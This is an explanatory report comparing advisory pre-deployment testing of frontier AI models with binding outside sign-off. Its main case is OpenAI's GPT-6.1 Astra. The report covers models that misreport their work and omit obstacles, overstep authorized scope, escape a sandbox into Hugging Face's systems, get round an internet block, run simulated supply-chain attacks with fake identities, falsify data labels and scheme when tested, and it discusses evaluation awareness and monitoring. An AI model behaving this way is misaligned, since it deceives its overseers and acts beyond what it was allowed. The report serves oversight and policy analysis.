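# Binding external sign-off versus advisory pre-deployment testing for frontier AI models

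## Outside advice, outside veto, and the powers between them

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model it had planned to launch in October. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government institutes and private organisations test many of them before release and give their findings to the developer, which then usually decides alone whether to release the model. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies disagree over whether this is enough or whether an outside body should have the power to stop a release.

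### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

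The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what actions it had taken, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. These reports indicate that the model got worse, and roughly in what areas, but not by how much.

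Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models. But a persistent model will also look for a way around whatever is stopping it, which is sometimes a lack of permission. Where to draw the line between persistence and overstepping is a judgment call, and OpenAI made it using a standard it had set itself.

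OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree to its decision. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported shortly afterwards that no law in force required third-party evaluation of a model, let alone a passing grade. If OpenAI had found the same test results tolerable, it could have launched in October as planned. It launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

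### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Deployment means putting a model into use, whether in a consumer product or through a paid connection that lets other firms build on it. Developers also use their own models internally, often before releasing them to the public, and a rule that covers only public release does not apply to this internal use.

OpenAI's main written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to extra precautions. The framework is an internal policy, as Fortune (2026) notes, so OpenAI both writes and applies it. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding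 each step. OpenAI released it anyway on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) pointed to the protections it had strengthened for the launch.

A behavioural red line is a limit on what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its developer or acting outside its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra missed a limit of this kind, which Jain called a "bar". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists tests for such tendencies. Testers check whether the model heeds warnings, whether it leaves a planted security hole alone, and whether it deceives users about its code or about a broken search tool.

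It is understandable that the Astra with dangerous abilities shipped and the Astra with bad habits did not, because refusals, identity checks and limits on who gets the strongest version work mainly against a user who wants to do harm. They do much less when the user is honest and the model exceeds its instructions, although monitoring can help with both. The two problems also call for different evidence. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a system, but how often it will exceed its instructions depends on the situation, including situations nobody thought to test.

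The contrast between the two models isn't perfectly clean, though. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. That finding is about the behaviour of a model OpenAI had already released.

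### Why redeployment is a separate decision

Redeployment is the release or return to service of a model that was withheld or withdrawn after crossing a behavioural red line. Testers search broadly before a first release because nobody knows whether the model has a particular fault, but before a redeployment they already know of one. The developer says it has fixed the fault, and someone has to judge whether it has or whether the model has merely stopped showing the fault under test. This is easier in one respect, because the testers know what to look for and have a test that the model once failed. But the developer can train the model against that test, which makes a pass weaker evidence than it would have been the first time.

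Claims of this sort were common in 2026, and developers mostly judged their own. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Citing retrospective testing, OpenAI later said that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, and that it had since trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. In September, another OpenAI agent got round a block on internet access during training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*). It has since resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping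 Prior Release* (2026). These decisions concerned training and safeguards more than the return of a withheld model, but in both cases OpenAI judged its own safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the closest thing to a redeployment in the Astra case. OpenAI reported that it and a sister model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as people intend), but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This is worryingly similar to one of the two faults that led to GPT-6.1 Astra being shelved. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a large improvement on the shelved model. OpenAI itself decided how much of this behaviour was acceptable.

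A rule on redeployment would also need to define which versions of a model it covers. Bloomberg describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a new version of Astra, so a rule that applied only to the identical model would miss it. A developer could avoid such a rule by retraining the model slightly and changing its version number.

### Who does the testing

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build the models and run most of the tests. The two most important government bodies here are UK AISI, which examined GPT-6 Astra for alignment and for how well overseers can monitor it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and later found new vulnerabilities by attacking the released system, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Developers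 do not need either body's consent to release a model.

An evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's case that the model is safe. This includes those two institutes and a range of private groups. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit, takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research, known for its work on deceptive behaviour in models, contributed an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra.

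Commercial firms also evaluate models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber abilities. In September, the consulting firm Accenture agreed to place embedded evaluators at Anthropic. These are outside evaluators who work inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

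### From advice to recall

What an outside body can do with its findings is a matter of degree. Running roughly from the weakest power to the strongest:

1. **Private advice** changes what the developer knows. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and found that an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. It told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes clear.
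2. **Published advice** changes what everyone else knows, so that customers, journalists and lawmakers can put pressure on the developer. It often arrives late. SecureBio published on 2 December, fifteen days after the release. UK AISI's results on the same model, including twelve successes in twelve attempts at its hardest simulated network attack, became public about two weeks after the release, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays the Guardian.
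3. **A duty to answer advice publicly** changes the cost of ignoring it. The developer may still go ahead, but it has to give its reasons, and people can quote them back later if things go wrong.
4. **A mandatory test without a veto** changes whether the evidence exists at all. The developer can no longer skip the test, and the rule can set how deep the test must go.
5. **A time-limited hold** changes the calendar. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators describes at least twenty as often necessary. When the hold runs out, the developer may release.
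6. **Required approval** changes what happens when nobody acts. The model stays off the market until the outside body says yes.
7. **Recall** changes the position of a model already in use, because an outside body can order it out of service. That takes technical means as well as legal ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill described on a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. A developer can do that on its own servers, but it can't do it to copies that other people have downloaded.

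In advisory testing, outsiders test the model, but the developer may reject their findings and deploy it anyway. Everything in the list down to the mandatory test is advisory in this sense. Binding sign-off means required approval. A veto is broader, covering any legal power to stop a deployment, either by withholding approval or by issuing an order. A hold is a veto that expires.

The ranking is rough, since a damning public report a week before launch might stop more releases than a hold that an agency never dares to use. Required approval differs most from the weaker powers because it blocks the release when an evaluator is short of staff, undecided or late, while under the others the release goes ahead. Whoever writes a recall power also has to specify who can lift the order and on what evidence. If the law doesn't specify this, the developer could end up deciding when to bring the model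 back.

### Who should have the last word

The developer knows the most about its model because it ran the training and has the records of internal use. In GPT-6.1 Astra's case, its own researchers caught the faults. The developer also gains the most from release. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and competing with Anthropic for business customers.

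People who would leave release decisions with developers emphasize that developers know their models best. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency czar, has argued that the companies should manage any safety risks. Others in that camp warn that restrictions on research could let China overtake the United States. An outside body that knows less than the developer may block a model that is safe enough or approve one that is too dangerous. Defenders of the present arrangement can also point out that OpenAI gave up the flagship launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, though no regulator required it to.

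The critics can answer that one act of restraint is weak evidence. The Journal called it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but such cases could be rare either because few models warranted it or because few developers were willing to do it. Customers and safety staff also wanted some of the same things here, since a model that misreports its own work is a worse product. Restraint would be harder with a model that pleases its users but endangers other people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this.

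There is more agreement that outsiders should examine frontier models than that they should have power over their release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for external evaluation of the industry's models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed the idea. A group of 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures from both companies, wants auditors inside frontier developers and "concrete safety requirements", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). A company can give an auditor full access and still release a model over the auditor's objections. Safety requirements could go further, depending on who enforces them.

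Much depends on whether the developer can share what it knows. A developer can hand over test results, logs and staff time, and an outside body with all of that might judge a claimed fix nearly as well as the people who made it. The outside body also doesn't share the developer's interest in the launch. But outside bodies have interests of their own. A government institute answers to politicians, and a private evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model.

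## How outside testers examine a model today and what happens to their findings

In the United States and Britain, outside testers usually see an unreleased model because its developer has agreed to show it to them. Their initial agreement determines much of what follows, including which version the testers get, how long they have it and what they may publish. The testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026 illustrates most of the steps, because OpenAI described the work of UK AISI and Apollo Research in its system card, the document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Drafting and redaction mostly happen in private, and the best evidence about them comes from other evaluations.

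### The agreement

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release and assessment and research afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. All five major American labs have now signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Participation is voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

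By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It's hard to tell how much difference they made, because CAISI gave the count but didn't say what it had found or how often a developer had changed or delayed a model as a result.

The agreements are mainly about national security, and CAISI's core work is on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. A model could be harmless in all of these areas and still have the kind of fault that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which may help officials who know about threats they can't discuss. But those officials can't publish the details of classified findings, so such findings can only serve as private advice.

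### The version and its safeguards

The developer then supplies a version of the model. Apollo Research received one that OpenAI describes as near-final and representative. Testers who wait for the finished model get it only days before launch, but if they start earlier, the developer may go on to change what they spent weeks testing. The developer can also respond to bad results by pointing to differences between the tested and released versions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that when UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter protections.

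Testers often want the protections off, though. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and UK AISI switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking activity, for its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Testing without filters measures what the model itself can and will do, but customers receive the model with its filters on, so a release decision needs tests of both. An attacker may find a way around a filter, but as long as the filters hold, results from an unprotected model overstate the danger to the public.

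Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. In another cyber exercise, UK AISI switched off the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and gave it live internet access so that it could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. UK AISI had told the agents which systems they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and it has named this as a possible cause. On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the remaining work. A body with the power to block releases would need to run similar tests and would face the same hazard.

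### Time, logs and staff

Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had four business days instead of the five OpenAI had promised, and it narrowed its assessment to fit. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

Testers can run a model thousands of times in three days. In one of Apollo's tests, the model worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI systems and could falsify data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, GPT-6 Astra never falsified the labels. Taken at face value, this is a very large improvement.

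Apollo thought that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were little help in judging whether the model was well or badly aligned, partly because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples included a remark that it was probably in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra's share rose to 50.6%. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The short testing period was the other reason. Apollo had only three days, and more runs in that time wouldn't have helped much, because it needed time to work out why the model was behaving well.

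To work that out, testers have to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Apollo had high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning for two of its three days. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare awareness rates with an older model.

Access to logs and staff matters even more after an incident, when investigators need to establish what happened inside the company. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got. But investigators can only object to gaps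 they notice, and if they had kept to the original two days, they would have based their report on a less complete record.

### Drafts, redactions and publication

The developer commonly sees a draft before anyone else does. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted nonpublic information. The two groups said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This unusually candid admission is probably the best available evidence that testers can soften a report without being ordered to.

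METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed a similar course. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR also stated that its summary covered the model's capacity to speed up AI research and did not assess the model's alignment. A reader who missed that statement could easily mistake the assessment for a general finding that the model is safe.

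A developer may reasonably want to check a draft to correct errors and remove details that would help a rival or an attacker. But some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. For instance, how a developer trained its model is commercially valuable, and it may also be the best explanation of why the model cheats. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

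The developer then decides whether to fix the fault, add a safeguard, dispute the finding or do nothing. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, but for many findings the public account is the developer's summary in its system card, and NPR notes that these cards can give little detail on how evaluators reached their results. The developer can also change the card later. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the card's alignment section to say that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

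### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of the model. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates in tests where deception would help it reach its goal. Anthropic said later versions behaved better, and it released one of them.

This is close to the best that advisory testing can offer, because the evaluator made a plain recommendation before the release and the developer published it with a reply. It's also a small version of the redeployment problem, since Anthropic decided for itself whether the later version had improved enough.

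UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra produced a more ambiguous result. The institute based a new test on recent incidents in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people's programs depend on. It gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the model interacted with, so it could not reach any real system. UK AISI wanted to see whether the model would stay inside the exercise or attack outside targets.

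In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra went onto the internet, where it created fake identities, deceived software developers and tried to slip malicious code into their projects. OpenAI reported in its system card that this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it happened in 2 of 500.

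UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, with a different figure. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two sets of figures may come from different runs or different ways of counting an attack, so the gap between 12% and 29.2% does not show that the model got worse during September. The comparison between models is more informative and suggests that, on this test, GPT-6 Astra overstepped several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

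How alarming this is depends partly on what the model believed. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. UK AISI was still running experiments to tell these explanations apart when OpenAI released the model.

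The model's requests for permission are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra asked before acting in 81% of cases, whereas the two earlier models never asked. But the reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and in 27% of cases it went ahead anyway, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

OpenAI released the model with its classifiers on and published the findings the same day. UK AISI agrees that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but adds that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary and could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model whenever the model operates tools. However, its own tests had shown that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI said it went ahead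 anyway because its alignment evaluations showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions.

Those evaluations were substantial. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target next to a very hard hacking problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation based on 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor.

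OpenAI had evidence that the new model was better at staying within its scope, and UK AISI had evidence that it was worse. Both may be right, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to avoid forbidden targets in general. OpenAI decided which tests deserved more weight. On 3 September, readers of the system card could not see the full disagreement because the passage on UK AISI's tests gave no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison became public 25 days later. The launch announcement left out the independent findings, as the security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

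The findings that OpenAI lists from UK AISI do not include a recommendation on whether to release the model. This makes them easier for a developer to deal with than Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4. A developer has to explain why it ignored advice against release, but it can publish a list of rates and caveats and go ahead with the release.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to deal with several of these problems at once. An evaluator already inside the company doesn't have to start from nothing a few days before a launch. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead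 the work at Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the appointment, it said the details of what evaluators could see and how they would report were still being worked out.

Publication was the difficult part. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

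The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator with an employee's access will learn things that a competitor would pay a great deal for. But the proposed remedies have drawbacks. Staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is present. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would shrink an already small pool of experts and make it harder to compare companies' practices.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators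 could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners matters because a right to approve a report is also a right to block it, and that right would apply to new partners, who are in the weakest position to object. OpenAI's position is better in principle, because readers who know that a report has major redactions can at least give it less weight. But they can't know whether a missing passage concerned a training technique or a danger.

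Evaluators have published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The voluntary accord that the leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to carry it out, so evaluators must still negotiate each of these terms with the company they want to examine.

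### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an outside evaluator who works in a developer's offices depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, in a case that included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. All three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had recently written publicly about the risks of AI.

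OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies. In a statement on 9 October, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had also uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

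Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outside parties. They also denied being the source of a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable model designs. Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. She wrote separately that the message to those who remained was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

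Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have a good reason it won't discuss, and a company about to let evaluators into its offices needs rules on what staff may hand over. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sides with the researchers and reports that most outside commentators do too, but those commentators have no more access to the investigation than other outsiders.

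The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. They have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a case involving an outside evaluator, after dealings the three believed senior management knew about. The cautious response is to send every question from an evaluator to the legal department. That would be a real loss, because evaluators can only request a log if they know it exists, and they often need an employee to tell them.

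OpenAI also said in its 9 October statement that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. By that date Anthropic had named an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI had not.

### What advice does well

One strength of advisory testing is speed. UK AISI built a new test from very recent incidents and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the launch. A statutory test would probably need a settled procedure, possibly with consultation and a right of appeal, so it could easily end up testing for last year's faults. CAISI says its agreements let it respond quickly as the technology changes.

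Advisers may also see more. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and they would probably be less willing to do so for an agency that could use the results to block a launch. A law could compel access, but a company could then supply only what the law lists. The METR and Redwood investigation is some evidence against this argument, because the two groups had no power over OpenAI and still had to ask for the missing transcripts.

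The strongest evidence for advisory testing comes from faults that the developer can fix. For example, CAISI's experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but later combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says this kind of collaboration provided rapid feedback that helped to resolve vulnerabilities. CAISI didn't need the power to block the product's release, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to fix the flaws.

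GPT-6 Astra's overstepping is harder to fix in this way. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated it in UK AISI's simulation, but that remedy works only if users think to spell out what the model must not do. If the developer tries to train the behaviour away instead, testers must again determine whether it is really gone or the model has only learned to pass the test.

Publicity can give advice some force. UK AISI's December results came from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. TRT Haber reports that UK AISI had shared the findings with the Prime Minister before he said it was time to draw a clear line on keeping human control over AI. On the day the results were published, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency,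 told British organisations to reconsider their risk assessments.

The publicity was also reasonably careful. UK AISI stressed that the simulation had no human defenders, that some standard Windows protections were off and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The findings alerted people who might have to defend a network, but they came too late to influence the release of either model. GPT-6 Astra had already been on the market for almost three months.

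### What the developer still controls

Some of that delay is unavoidable. A tester can't run a test before somebody has built it. If the Zero Energy range did not yet exist in September, a body with a veto would not have known what GPT-6 Astra could do to it either. Other delays are the developer's choice. OpenAI set the launch date, which left Apollo with three days and UK AISI with unfinished follow-up experiments.

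A tester's advisory status matters most when the evidence about a model's behaviour is unclear, as it often will be. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence in either direction. Because Apollo was only an adviser, its uncertainty did not delay deployment. This gives developers a bad incentive to keep testing short, since a shorter testing period makes an inconclusive result more likely and such a result has no consequences for them.

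The developer's control over access works in a similar way. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence and was US science envoy for AI under Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If a developer dropped an evaluator for being too blunt, the public would struggle to tell that from an ordinary change of supplier. Embedded evaluators have more to lose than occasional testers because their whole method depends on remaining inside the company.

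Better terms would fix part of this. A developer could promise a minimum testing period, full transcripts and unrestricted publication, and some of what Anthropic and OpenAI said in September was similar. Such promises would inform the developer and the public better. But the pledges, as reported, concern access and publication, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

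## Two rival designs: mandatory testing without a veto, and power to block

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published rival proposals for a federal law on frontier AI, eight days apart. Both companies want Congress to require outside evaluation, but they disagree about what should happen when an evaluator finds a serious problem. OpenAI would make the developer publish the finding and its response. Anthropic would let a government agency take action against the developer, which could include stopping a deployment. In July the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body whose tests models would eventually have to pass before entering the American market.

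### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would give most of the work to CAISI. Congress would make the office permanent, fund it and let it recruit quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains with those safeguards on.

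CAISI's role would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments." The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to tell the public about CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI doesn't specify in the blueprint how full this disclosure must be. If developers had to publish findings in full, for example, readers of GPT-6 Astra's system card would have had UK AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on launch day.

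CAISI would also have to finish within a period set by statute. If it missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy without penalty. OpenAI leaves the length of the period to Congress.

Other parts of the blueprint would cover what a pre-release evaluation misses. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the leading developers, including their internal use of highly capable models and how they monitor it. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had never undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give a developer that sells to the government a reason to wait for CAISI even after the deadline had passed. As worded, though, the ban would not apply to a model that had been evaluated and done poorly.

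### Why OpenAI would leave the decision with developers

OpenAI writes in the blueprint that companies should not set the rules for AI on their own and that this is ultimately a job for democratic governments. That is hard to reconcile with leaving each release decision to the developer. OpenAI could answer that governments would write the rules and companies would follow them, as in most industries, but the blueprint sets no limit on how much risk a released model may carry. A developer would have to explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed", and no outside body could hold up the release because the explanation was poor.

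One of OpenAI's reasons is that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Developers could still show their models to private evaluators and independent researchers before or during CAISI's review. This is a good argument for having several evaluators but a weaker one against a veto, because several evaluators can advise one body that makes the decision. Under the blueprint, the developer alone would make that decision.

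OpenAI also wants to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing models in frequent steps and learning from how people use them. Requiring weeks of review for every new version would delay repairs, and a developer might respond by releasing changes in larger batches, each with more that could go wrong. The blueprint therefore calls for clear thresholds that determine when a later version needs a fresh evaluation.

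Another argument against a veto is CAISI's inexperience. OpenAI wants Congress to add new responsibilities gradually, as CAISI gets the staff and money to carry them out. An agency without enough experts would make bad decisions if it had to approve every model. But this only supports starting without a veto, and OpenAI itself says that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as the risks become clearer.

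Delay can also harm security. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government, allies and the defenders of critical infrastructure need quick access to the most capable models to stay ahead of attackers. Slow approval could leave these users with weaker tools, although a law could give them early access to a model while keeping it off general sale.

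OpenAI's position hardened in some respects over the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. He also wanted developers to be required to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that they had effective safeguards. But he cited the June blueprint as the path to a federal law and did not ask for a public power to block a release. Under its own Preparedness Framework, he wrote, OpenAI would slow or stop systems it could not safeguard.

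### A gate limited by CAISI's capacity

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) argues that the proposed gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The deadline is the main reason. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and the legal limit is eight weeks. If five developers submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes three evaluations in time. It starts the other two after six weeks and is still working on them when the developers become free to release.

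The law would therefore be weakest when many powerful models arrived at once, which is probably when it would matter most. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could time its release for a busy month. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. He expects this budget to fall short for expert staff and classified facilities more than for computing power, since running a model costs far less than training one.

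With enough money to be fully staffed, CAISI would finish every evaluation, but a developer could still release a model that CAISI had warned against. Khan describes this as a well-funded government testing team attached to a disclosure requirement, and says that "mandatory" here becomes closer to "advisory".

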